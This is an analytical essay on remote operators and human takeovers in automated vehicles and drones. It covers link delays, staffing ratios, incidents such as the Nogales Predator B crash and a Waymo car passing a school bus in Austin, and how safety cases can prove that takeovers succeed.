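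An alert can replace the jolt that an operator on board would feel in a collision. Waymo told the senator that it designs its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, and its cars to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. But the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, so the operator also needs to see what the car has hit, and the car has to wait for the operator to check before it moves. Waymo's response to a crash in Santa Monica was better. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked, hit a student and stopped in its lane. The student got up and walked to the kerb. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road.

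People often hear that something has changed before they know what it is, as when an engine runs down or a wheel drifts onto gravel. A cheap microphone can restore much of this for a remote operator. Zoox's reply mentions a tool that gives its remote staff data from the car's sensors, including sound. Motional gives its staff the exterior cameras and sensors but no sound from the cabin. This protects passengers' privacy, but the staff would not hear a passenger shout that somebody's coat was caught in the door.

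A smell of fuel or hot wiring can warn a crew before they see smoke. Detectors for smoke, heat and fuel vapour cover the sources that designers expect, and they work even in sealed compartments where no crew member could smell anything. But a person on board may notice a smell that the detectors weren't designed to pick up, or one from a place where nobody thought to install a detector.

Sight is the hardest sense to replace. People judge distance by using both eyes, moving their heads and watching how quickly objects grow. An ordinary screen removes the first two cues. A narrow camera view also cuts off the edges of the scene, which give a driver much of her sense of speed and let her notice a cyclist drawing level. The operator's station can display measured distances and speeds, add side views or use a headset with a separate image for each eye. But extra video takes more data, so over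 a weak mobile connection the picture may be coarser or arrive later.

The operator also has to trust that the camera is pointing where it seems to be pointing. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a landing in November 2006 by a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft. A fault in the camera interface altered the view, and the pilot steered the aircraft off the side of the runway.

Remote operators are not in danger if the vehicle crashes. They may therefore take less care, just as people in simulators perceive less risk, or they may stay calmer in an emergency. Being in danger doesn't reliably keep people attentive, since Uber's safety driver and Google's commuters were in moving cars when they looked away. Companies use supervision instead to keep remote operators careful. Tesla audits randomly chosen requests for help and takes staff off duty for coaching if they lacked knowledge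 they needed. Waymo tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months.

### Nogales

A Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 while patrolling the southern US border at night for Customs and Border Protection. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from one of two nearly identical consoles at an Army airfield, and a Border Patrol agent was operating the camera from the other.

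One lever had different functions on the two consoles. On the console in control of the aircraft, pushing it forward opened the fuel valve and moving it to the middle closed the valve. On the camera console, it adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle. If the pilot's console failed, he could transfer control to the camera console, whose lever would then control the fuel. The checklist therefore included a step to match the levers' positions before the transfer.

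That night, the pilot's console froze. He phoned his instructor, who was in a building across the ramp, then moved to the camera console and transferred control without consulting the checklist. The lever was in the middle position, so the transfer cut off the fuel and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. On board, he would almost certainly have heard and felt the engine stop. The camera console's head-up display showed no engine data, because camera operators don't normally use that data. A lower screen listed faults without putting the urgent ones first, and the station used the same tone for every fault. The NTSB found that the second console was working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

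The aircraft was now running on batteries and shut down some equipment to save power, including its satellite link and its transponder, which tells air traffic controllers an aircraft's position and altitude. The pilot probably had a blank display and couldn't tell whether the second console had frozen too. He sent the aircraft onto the route programmed for a lost link. It glided along that route until it was too low for line-of-sight radio contact, and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

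According to NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), the probable causes were that the pilot had not used the checklist and that no flight instructor was in the control station, although the pilot's approval to fly the Predator B required one. The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, which has no such lever, but only 27 on the B. The consoles had also frozen nine times in three months, including twice on the day of the crash before take-off. After the last of these, staff swapped a circuit board between the two consoles, which the NTSB pointed out could simply move the fault to the backup.

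At Nogales, the pilot's lack of the sensory cues he would have had on board made it harder to recover from his first mistake, but did not cause it. A lever with two functions could mislead a pilot on any flight deck, and pilots can shut down an engine by accident without changing consoles. In August 2006, a pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada did so by pressing the wrong switch while trying to raise a Predator's landing gear, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. Two years earlier, a Coast Guard crew flying a similar aircraft cut off its fuel while changing consoles, but managed to restart the engine.

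After the crash, designers proposed that the station should block a transfer of control if the lever positions did not match. Operators would then not have to remember a checklist step in an emergency. This change would not alert an operator if the engine had stopped for some other reason, so the NTSB also asked for distinct alerts, ranked by urgency. The NTSB also wanted a backup pilot, or someone who could provide the same level of safety, to be readily available on every flight.

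### When the link fails

The Nogales aircraft's lost-link route was a loop of set positions and altitudes. In an ordinary link failure, the aircraft would fly this loop with its engine running until the pilot regained contact. If nobody did, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the loop, because it had no way to land.

The NTSB found that the contractor who designed these lost-link routes had no standard, safety-based method for choosing them and gave too little thought to the people and property below. Pilots did not fully understand the routes either. One pilot entered the lost-link altitude at take-off but did not raise it when the mission moved to an area that needed a higher one. If the link had failed there, the aircraft would have flown lower than intended, perhaps below its reserved airspace, and the pilot would have had less chance of regaining contact. Customs and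 Border Protection had changed some routes without telling air traffic control. The NTSB recommended routes that end in a safe zone for a crash landing, and training so that pilots know what the aircraft will do.

A car or truck can stop, which makes a lost link easier to plan for. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars stop in a safe position if the connection drops while someone is helping them. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats such stops as evidence that the cars depend on timely help, while the companies present them as evidence that the cars are safe without it. Both can be right, because a car may be able to stop by itself but need a person's help to continue.

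This argument is weaker for remote driving. Suppose the link to a remotely driven car fails at 50 km/h. If the car takes half a second to detect the failure and then brakes at 4 m/s², it travels about 31 metres before it stops. It has to steer itself over that distance, perhaps round a bend, so it needs some of the equipment of an automated car.

### What a delay does

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. A remote driver whose picture is 250 milliseconds old sees the car that far behind its true position. Any response then has to travel back:

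distance before the car responds = speed × (picture delay + reaction time + command delay)

The companies gave Markey these figures for the delay in one direction:

| Company and route | Typical one-way delay | Travel at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Motional, vehicle to staff | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
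| Motional, staff to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m |

Typical delays don't show how long the worst ones are. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, or 6.9 metres of travel, and Zoox's was 333 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

Delay also makes steering less stable. Imagine that a car has drifted from the middle of its lane and the remote driver brings it back at a speed proportional to the error on the screen:

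sideways speed towards the middle = k × (error T seconds ago)

Here k describes how briskly the driver corrects, and T is the total delay, including the driver's reaction time. In this simple model, the car returns smoothly if k × T is below about 0.37. Above that value it overshoots and swings from side to side, and above about 1.57 the swings grow.

If a driver on board has a k of 1.5 per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the product is 0.3 and the car returns smoothly. Motional's two delays add 0.38 seconds, which raises the product to 0.87 and makes the car weave. Bainbridge described similar swings in operators who had lost their manual skill, but with this much delay a skilled driver would cause them too. The remote driver can stop the weaving by correcting less than half as briskly, but will then need more room or a lower speed. Motional does not use its link to steer. A real car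 is harder to steady than this model, because turning the wheel changes the car's heading before its position.

The senator's staff cite 2019 research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No single limit on delay can suit every speed, because in 300 milliseconds a car travels 4.2 metres at 50 km/h but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, the highest speed at which Tesla lets its remote staff drive.

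### Driving the car or advising it

Of the seven companies, only Tesla allows remote driving. In its reply, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a compromising position without waiting for somebody to reach it. The car must be stationary when the operator starts, and the system first checks the quality of the connection. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. In February 2026, Waymo said nobody had yet used the tool outside training.

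In other cases, the companies describe remote assistance. A Waymo car may send remote staff a question, such as whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty or which way to go around an obstacle. While the car waits, its software decides whether to keep driving or stay stopped, and it usually resolves the question before anyone answers. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the transmission delay in both directions.

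The time an agent takes to answer matters much more than the network delay. If an answer takes five seconds, the extra 100 milliseconds each way to Waymo's staff abroad adds about 4% to the wait. The senator's report is right that nobody has set a safe delay for remote assistance, but a limit on transmission time alone would not cover most of the wait. A better requirement would limit how out of date the agent's view of the scene can be, and make the car check whether the scene has changed before acting on the answer.

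About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. The inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no other company with a similar policy. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in the road rules of the places they serve, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States. A US licence would show that an agent had once passed a test of American road rules, but not that they could understand an unfamiliar junction from a screen in a few seconds.

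Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audit its remote assistance in 2025. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its policies and practices follow an industry code. This is useful evidence about training and procedure, but how often the agents answer wrongly would better show how well they do their job.

Official rules don't yet fill these gaps. According to the senator's report, no US federal standard governs remote assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group on automated driving lists remote assistance among the subjects the original global rules did not cover. The British proposal on police instructions would also let manufacturers respond to those instructions by remote intervention.

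### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, followed dangerous advice from a remote agent, although every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore such advice. NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a school bus picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, none identified as automated, also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

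The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad does not explain the mistake. The NTSB has not determined the cause. The agent may have had an unclear or outdated picture, or may have misread a clear, current one. The agent could also have assumed that the bus was not loading because four vehicles had already driven by.

The companies' assurance is believable for some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist about to enter it, the car can wait, and Waymo has published a video of one doing so. But the car in Austin requested help with something it could not resolve by itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The car's own checks therefore give the least protection against an agent's error when the car most needs help.

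This reverses the roles in TCAS, where the machine advises and the pilot acts. In both cases, the one who acts needs independent information to catch bad advice. For a school bus, Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that would let the car proceed. The car could also stay stopped while it detected an extended stop arm, whatever the agent said. Either measure would add some delay, which matters little when the car has already stopped and children are crossing.

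*Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) describes a harder version of the problem on a highly automated warship. If an automatic recovery system fails before anybody calls the operator, the operator steps in late, with more damage to deal with and little understanding of how it happened. The operator may first have to find out where help is needed. The paper offers an argument, not experimental results, but part of it applies to remote agents, who join a vehicle's journey only after it has met something it could not resolve. The agents usually have one advantage over the warship's operator, because a damaged ship may keep getting worse, while Motional says that most of its requests come from cars that are stationary or moving very slowly.

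### How many vehicles one person can serve

A remote driver can drive only one vehicle at a time. An agent who answers short questions can serve many. If requests are spread evenly, then

vehicles per agent = share of time the agent is busy / (requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request)

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Some of those vehicles will be charging or parked. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, so if moving vehicles averaged 20 mph, about 1,200 would be driving at a typical moment, or 17 per agent.

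Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) takes the ratio of agents to cars as a sign that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasts this with China, where it says regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule. The ratio rules out the idea that people are secretly driving all of Waymo's cars, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help. For each agent on duty, the cars drive a combined total of about 340 miles every hour. An agent who spent 30 seconds on each request and never paused could answer 120 requests in that hour, or one every 2.8 miles. Outsiders can't tell how close Waymo comes to that rate, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help.

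As the cars improve, they should need remote help less often, but the remaining requests may be harder to resolve. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. If the remaining requests take longer, the number of vehicles each agent can support will grow more slowly than the requests decline.

A large pool of staff copes well with ordinary variation in demand. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet needs a remote driver 10% of the time. With five vehicles and one driver, two or more vehicles will need the driver at once about 8% of the time. With 100 vehicles and 20 drivers, the same ratio, demand will exceed the number of drivers less than 0.1% of the time.

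The same is true of assistance. If each of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles made two requests an hour and each took 30 seconds, an average of 50 of the 70 agents would be busy. A standard queueing formula predicts that only about one request in 200 would have to wait, usually for a second or two. These request rates are invented, but a company with similar figures could reasonably think it had plenty of staff.

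Both calculations assume that vehicles need help independently of each other. That assumption failed in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, because dark traffic lights caused many cars to request help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that requests to check dark junctions spiked and created a backlog. Some replies came late enough to add to the congestion.

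If the 1,500 cars that stalled had each sent one request at once, and each request took 30 seconds to answer, 70 agents would have needed about 11 minutes to answer them. By then, many of the cars could have reached another dark junction and sent another request. Adding agents does not solve this if the fleet grows too, because one power cut then affects more cars.

Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It later began a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. That should reduce the number of cars that request help from agents, and is probably a better remedy than employing hundreds of agents to wait for the next power cut. But the update deals only with power cuts, and a flood or an earthquake could make every car request help at once with a different problem.

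Zoox limits demand more directly. It monitors how busy its remote staff are across its centres, and can bring in more staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars out of service works well when demand builds over the course of an hour, but in a sudden emergency the cars already on the road still need somewhere safe to go and may have to find it before anyone answers.

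## What evidence can prove about a takeover

No single test can settle whether a driver on a motorway, or a remote agent at a desk, will respond well when a vehicle needs them. A developer has to combine several kinds of evidence in one safety case. For a takeover, the case rests on six claims:

1. The machine detects in time that it needs the operator.
2. The operator notices the request.
3. The operator is available.
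4. The operator's response is correct.
5. If it is not, the machine copes.
6. The assumptions behind the other claims still hold once the vehicle is in service.

Small failures across the claims in this list add up. Suppose, for illustration, that operators miss 0.1% of requests, are unavailable for another 0.1% and respond wrongly to another 0.1%. They then fail on 0.3% of requests, even though each claim about them holds 99.9% of the time.

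In Hawkins and colleagues' safety case pattern, most of these claims would support a broader claim that the machine stays safe whenever it crosses the boundary of its operational design domain. The pattern also marks where the developer must argue separately that a piece of evidence deserves confidence. For example, a report may show that 20 drivers took over safely, but the developer still has to explain why those drivers resemble the people who will buy the car.

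### Detecting the need and reaching the operator

To support the first claim, developers have to find how a takeover request could fail to come or come too late. Many use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They draw the driver, the automation and the car as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, mistimed, or stopped too soon. For example, the car might reach roadworks without issuing a takeover request, or cancel the request before the driver has control. They then look for causes, including miscommunication between the driver and the car when no part has failed.

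Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite an analysis of this kind that found 87 potentially unsafe control actions for an automated lane keeping system. A related study, sponsored by NHTSA, examined a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur" for hazards in lane changing and lane centring and for the events that could trigger them. The main weakness of such analyses is that they contain only what the analysts thought of. We can't tell from a list of 87 how many unsafe actions the analysts missed, or how often any unsafe action would happen.

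Developers then test whether the car detects the conditions on the list. Simulation lets them stage rare and dangerous events cheaply, before a finished car exists, but they have to show that the simulation is realistic enough. Feeding it signals from real sensors helps. Tests on a track or road use the real car but can cover only a few of the situations it will meet.

A task analysis is a good start for the second claim. It breaks the takeover into steps and records what the driver needs for each, such as hearing a tone while wearing headphones. But it describes the driver the designer has in mind, so developers can check it with simulator trials that count how many people notice the request. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) offers a checklist for this work, written mostly by engineers from car manufacturers and suppliers.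 One of its 155 main questions is whether the car's interface conveys how urgent a message is. The sub-questions include whether high-priority messages reach more than one sense and whether warnings direct the user towards the danger. "No" can be an acceptable answer, so a completed checklist shows that the developers considered a problem, whether or not they solved it.

To support the third claim, the developer can test the driver monitor, and an operator of remote vehicles can use staffing records. Staged tests with closed eyes and empty seats can help show that a driver is available, but they provide little evidence that the driver is ready. Staffing records from ordinary days don't cover a city-wide power cut.

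All three claims also depend on people outside the vehicle. An employer may expect commuters to join video calls, a dealer may explain the takeover request badly, and a road crew may set out cones in an arrangement new to the car. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a York research programme and found only one that used a method for studying this wider system of work. That project, on an AI tool for ambulance calls, used observation and interviews to examine people, tasks, tools, the organisation, and the physical and external environments.

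Another of the 22 projects built a neural network to predict how drivers would take over, and described its framework as human-centred. Preston and colleagues disagree with that description because the project concentrated on the driver and the machine. Their criticism is reasonable, but they judged the projects afterwards and did not show that the faults they found had made any of them less safe. They are still developing their own framework for human-centred assurance, so a manufacturer can use their questions but can't yet claim to have followed their method.

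### Controllability when control is shared

For the fourth claim, that the response is correct, carmakers already have a measure called controllability. It comes from ISO 26262, the automotive standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often cars are in a situation where it could happen, and how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. The last rating has four classes, shown here with the resulting integrity level for a potentially fatal event in a common driving situation:

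| Class | Share of people who can usually avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Practically everyone | None required |
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

The integrity level determines how rigorously engineers must develop the system. Weitzel notes in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* (2013) that level D allows less than one hardware failure in 100 million operating hours. A better controllability rating lets a manufacturer meet less strict requirements, so optimistic assumptions about drivers can lead to a less reliable system, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots did on the 737 MAX.

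Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, argues that engineers must rethink controllability when driver and machine share control. She finds that the traditional approach assumes that the driver is always in control of the car and responsible for it, that the driver knows what is happening around the car because they are part of the control loop, and that a system that fails can safely switch itself off.

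These assumptions work for a faulty engine controller. One target in her thesis allows the car to exceed the driver's requested acceleration by at most 1.5 m/s² for one second, which adds about 5 km/h. A driver with a foot on the pedal can lift it or brake. A Level 3 driver may be reading with both feet on the floor, so there is no pedal position to compare with the car's acceleration. The system also cannot simply switch off, because nobody else is driving.

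Monkhouse would therefore define hazards by what someone outside the car could observe, such as a failure to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. She also extends STPA with questions about which driving tasks belong to the person and which to the machine, who monitors each task, and how their views of the situation could differ. Her evidence comes from case studies, including one on automated lane keeping, and she carried out most of them herself. She calls the method a proof of concept and says it needs further evaluation before engineers can rely on it in product development. It can uncover causes that a traditional analysis would miss, but it doesn't provide a percentage to replace the old one.

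The old percentages can still be useful if engineers state which drivers they cover. Suppose that when a request comes, 60% of drivers are watching the road and 40% are reading, and that 99.5% of the first group cope but only 85% of the second. Overall, 93.7% cope, which would put the event in class C2. For the drivers who are reading, as the system allows, it belongs in C3. A safety case for Level 3 should use C3, because a driver doing what the manufacturer permits should be at least as well protected as the average driver.

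### How many successful trials are enough

Engineers can estimate these percentages by giving drivers a takeover and counting how many avoid a crash. If every driver succeeds, the success rate that the trial supports at 95% confidence is

supported success rate = 0.05^(1 / number of drivers)

If the true rate were below this value, an unbroken run of successes would occur less than 5% of the time. The results are less impressive than the runs that produce them:

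| Drivers tested, with no failure | Success rate supported |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

According to Weitzel, 20 successes in 20 trials are enough for class C2 under an earlier European code of practice for driver assistance. Strictly, 20 trials are too few, since C2 starts at a 90% success rate. The code also describes statistical proof of C1 as too much effort, so companies commonly rely on expert judgement to separate C1 from C2.

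If one of 20 drivers fails, the supported success rate falls to about 78%. To support a 99% rate with one failure, a developer needs to test about 473 drivers, compared with 299 if none fail.

The test also rejects many good designs. If 95% of drivers would cope with a takeover, 20 drivers in a row will succeed only about 36% of the time. A developer who fails the test will be tempted to adjust the design slightly and try again. If five variants all have a true success rate of 86%, each has about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The safety case should therefore include every trial, and the developer should set the number of participants and define failure before testing begins.

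Repeated takeovers by the same person provide less evidence than the same number of takeovers by different people. In the simulator experiment by Liang and colleagues, 57 drivers made 466 takeovers. If we suppose that none ended in a crash and that the takeovers were independent, they would support a success rate of 99.4%. But a driver who copes once will probably cope again. If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between one person's results, the 466 takeovers provide about as much information as 100 independent ones and support a success rate of 97%.

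Expert reviewers can cover more situations than a trial with hundreds of drivers. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* compares ratings by 15 experts with the judgements of 49 ordinary drivers in seven simulated scenarios. Such comparisons are valuable because they test the experts as well as the car. But if experts agree that drivers will cope, the developer has only the opinions of people who may all have similar training, and has not observed any driver coping.

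### Whether a trial resembles ordinary use

The formula assumes that the participants, the car and the traffic in the trial represent those in service. If they don't, 3,000 successes may be no stronger evidence than 30, because a larger sample does not remove a bias that affects everyone in it.

Simulators are more reliable for comparing designs than for estimating failure rates. If drivers notice one warning more often than another in a simulator, the same will probably be true on the road. Researchers call this relative validity. Absolute validity, in which the simulator produces the same numbers as the road, is much harder to show. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road research in which drivers responded faster than in simulators, so simulator results may sometimes make a car look worse than it is. However, faster responses don't prove that the drivers took over better.

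The length of a trial also matters, because one that ends ten seconds after the request may count a takeover as successful before the driver has finished it. In another road study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to looking at the road ahead as much as in manual driving. Hawkins and colleagues cite about 35 seconds for a driver to stabilise a car's steering after a handover. A car at 130 km/h travels more than 1.2 kilometres in that time.

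Researchers can't let an unproven system drive ordinary people through dangerous traffic, so road trials often use a "Wizard-of-Oz" car, in which a hidden person drives and the participant experiences the car as automated. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a Renault Espace, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A professional driver in front imitated an automated lane keeping system in Dutch traffic jams, while an experimenter triggered the takeover requests.

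The assessors generally kept monitoring the traffic, although their instructions allowed them to look away. This is useful evidence about what experts think a careful user should do, but weak evidence about owners, who will not be professional judges of driving and will not have a researcher beside them asking them to describe their thoughts. The assessors also knew they were in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, and they pressed buttons to take over but never steered it. The experiment could therefore explore their reasoning, but could not show whether they would have controlled the car safely.

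Volunteers expect something to happen in almost any trial. Researchers can reduce this expectation by telling participants that the study is about something else, such as the comfort of the seats, and issuing one unannounced takeover request after an hour. Only that first request comes as a surprise, so each person provides one useful result. Supporting a 99.9% success rate would then take about 3,000 people, so developers can rarely combine realistic surprise with many inexpensive repetitions.

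Practice also makes later results hard to interpret. In studies that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, drivers took over faster after several rides. A safety case that uses the average of all rides will therefore overestimate how quickly a new owner responds to her first request. Owners gain experience too, but someone who handles one request a month gets much less practice than a participant who handles nine in an afternoon.

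Over months of use, drivers may learn what the request means and become better at answering it. They may also stop taking it seriously, or lose some driving skill. Cao and colleagues name skill loss and excessive trust as the main long-term risks, and ask developers to keep studying them after launch. To measure the net effect before launch, a company could lend cars to 100 drivers for six months and collect 600 takeovers at one request per driver per month. Even if all of them succeeded and were independent, they would support a success rate of only 99.5%. A longer loan would show more about changes in behaviour, but it would delay the product, and the software might change before the trial ended.

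### Estimating human error without thousands of trials

Engineers in the nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of data because emergencies were too rare to show how operators behaved. They developed human reliability methods that estimate the probability of error from features of the task.

An analyst using the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) breaks the task into steps, looks up an error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. They then combine the steps in a tree that shows where each error leads and whether the person can recover. Suppose a driver has a 0.2% chance of failing to notice a request, a 1% chance of choosing the wrong action, and a 0.3% chance of carrying out the right action badly. If nothing catches these errors, the takeover fails about 1.5% of the time.

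The method also allows for errors that make others more likely. In THERP, if an operator has a 1% chance of making an error at one step, and "moderate" dependence links it to an error already made at the step before, the probability becomes

(1 + 6 × 0.01) / 7 = 15%

A driver who has misunderstood the warning, for example, is more likely to choose the wrong action.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker. The analyst chooses a general type of task with a basic error probability, then multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

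multiplier = (largest effect − 1) × share of that effect present + 1

Two analysts can both follow the method correctly and get very different results. Suppose the basic probability of error is 0.3% and a shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11. An analyst who thinks 40% of the full effect is present multiplies by 5 and gets 1.5%. Another who thinks 80% is present multiplies by 9 and gets 2.7%. Unfamiliarity can multiply the probability further, by up to 17. If the first analyst judges that 25% of that effect applies and the second judges that 75% does, their results rise to 7.5% and 35%.

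Besides the spread between analysts, critics of using these methods for new automation point out that the methods were developed for trained staff doing known tasks, often with a written procedure. A Level 3 driver may have no procedure or training, and may be reading a book. The hardest part of her task, understanding the road, doesn't divide neatly into steps. Monkhouse discusses the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's view that analysts often cannot fully describe systems of people and technology. If so, a calculation based on listed steps will leave out some of the ways a takeover can fail.

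Supporters can reply that the alternative is to assume the operator always responds correctly, which means an error rate of zero. An estimate of between 1% and 10% would at least show that this assumption is unrealistic. The analysis may also show which step contributes most to the error rate, and so where a better display or more time would help.

The supporters' argument justifies using these methods to find weak steps and decide what to test, but not putting the estimate straight into a safety case. Developers should compare the prediction with trials of the actual system. If the predicted failure rate is 1.5%, 300 independent takeovers should produce about four or five failures. If the prediction were right, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing none. A predicted rate of one in 100,000 can't be checked this way, so its apparent precision is no reason to trust it more.

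### When the operator and the machine fail together

The fifth claim offers a way around the need for near-perfect drivers, because the machine can protect them when they fail. Return to the person who fails in 0.3% of requests, and suppose that the automatic stop then fails in 1% of those cases:

0.003 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000 requests

This would be a large improvement without requiring either the driver or the machine to be extraordinarily reliable. However, the 1% has to be the rate at which the stop fails when the driver has also failed. A manufacturer doesn't measure that rate by testing the stop in dry weather on an empty track.

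The same cause can defeat both. Low sun may dazzle a driver who looks up and also blind the camera. An electrical fault may silence the takeover request and reduce the braking. Cao and colleagues point out that a car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre when its automated driving has reached a limit, so some of the information it normally uses will probably be missing. If shared causes raise the stop's failure rate from 1% to 20% in these cases, the result is

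0.003 × 0.20 = 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000 requests

This is 20 times the earlier figure, although the driver is no worse and the stop may still work 99% of the time in the manufacturer's ordinary tests. A shared cause needs to be present in only about 19% of the driver's failures to produce this increase, if the stop always fails when the cause is present and fails 1% of the time otherwise.

Even 3 in 100,000 may be too low, because the automatic stop can't help a driver whose response has already switched the system off. In the original example, a third of the driver's failures were wrong responses. If the machine offers no other protection, those failures alone amount to 1 in 1,000 requests. Before multiplying the two probabilities, a developer must show that the machine can still act after each kind of human failure. Emergency braking that remains active after a takeover would help with some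 wrong responses, but the developer would need separate evidence that it works.

Testing the driver and machine together could avoid these assumptions, but supporting a joint failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would take about 100,000 requests without a joint failure. Testing each separately is feasible, since about 1,000 successful takeovers would support a human failure rate of 0.3%, and 299 successful stops would support a machine failure rate of 1%. The developer then has to use some of the remaining effort to look for causes that could make both fail, and to test the stop under the conditions in which drivers actually failed. Three hundred stops in glare, in spray and with faulty sensors would justify multiplying the two rates much better than 3,000 in good weather.

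### Checking the assumptions in service

Fleets can provide data on more takeover requests than trials can. If 10,000 cars each issue one request a week, they produce 3,000 in just over two days. The drivers are owners who are not expecting a test, and some have used the system for months. The sixth claim therefore depends on the manufacturer collecting this evidence and changing or withdrawing the system if the assumptions turn out to be wrong.

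Each earlier claim needs a measure. The manufacturer can record how much time was left when the car issued a request, how many requests went unanswered, and whether the driver was looking at the road. To assess the driver's response, it needs steering and braking data from at least the next half minute, not just from the moment the system switched off. It also needs to know where each automatic stop ended. The critical incident reports that the UN proposals would require cover only part of this.

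Cao and colleagues want manufacturers to gather anonymous statistics on misuse, though they recognise that privacy and the available sensors may limit what manufacturers can collect. Missing data can bias the result. If owners who watch films at the wheel are the most likely to refuse data collection, the statistics will understate misuse.

The main objection to monitoring after launch is that the company learns from harm. The first customers become test subjects, and so do nearby motorcyclists and pedestrians, who never agreed to it. Calling the process "continuous improvement" doesn't make the first injury more acceptable. Critics can also fairly suspect that a company that expects to collect data after launch will put less effort into finding problems beforehand.

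Supporters answer that most of the useful evidence comes from events without injuries. A driver who responds after nine seconds, or swerves and recovers, can reveal a problem before it causes a crash. This argument is good for frequent problems that give such signs, but less convincing for rare combinations, such as a blinded camera and a dazzled driver, which may produce no near misses before the first collision. Late responses could also become less common while quick but wrong ones become more common.

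A manufacturer can limit the harm by launching with a small fleet. Suppose its trials before launch show only that the human fails in at most 1% of takeover requests and the automatic stop fails at most 1% of the time. If the failures are independent and the stop remains available, both could fail in up to 1 in 10,000 requests. With 100 cars and one request per car each week, there would be 3,000 requests in 30 weeks and at most 0.3 expected joint failures. With 10,000 cars over the same period, there could be up to 30. If a shared cause raises the stop's failure rate to 20%, the small fleet could have six joint failures and the large one 600. Not every joint failure would cause a crash, but the difference is large enough to justify a slow launch.

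The manufacturer should also decide in advance what result would make it stop. Otherwise, it can dismiss each bad takeover as one driver's mistake. Someone outside the team selling the car should see the data. The evidence available at launch should be strong enough by itself to justify the first 30 weeks.

Software updates complicate this approach. If the company changes the timing of takeover requests every three months, a fleet of 100 cars will produce only about 1,300 requests for each version. It will never reach 3,000 unless the company can show that the earlier results still apply. That may be easy after a small map correction, but the company would have to repeat at least some of the trials after introducing a new camera system or a different warning, because drivers' experience with the old version could help them or lead them to expect the wrong thing.
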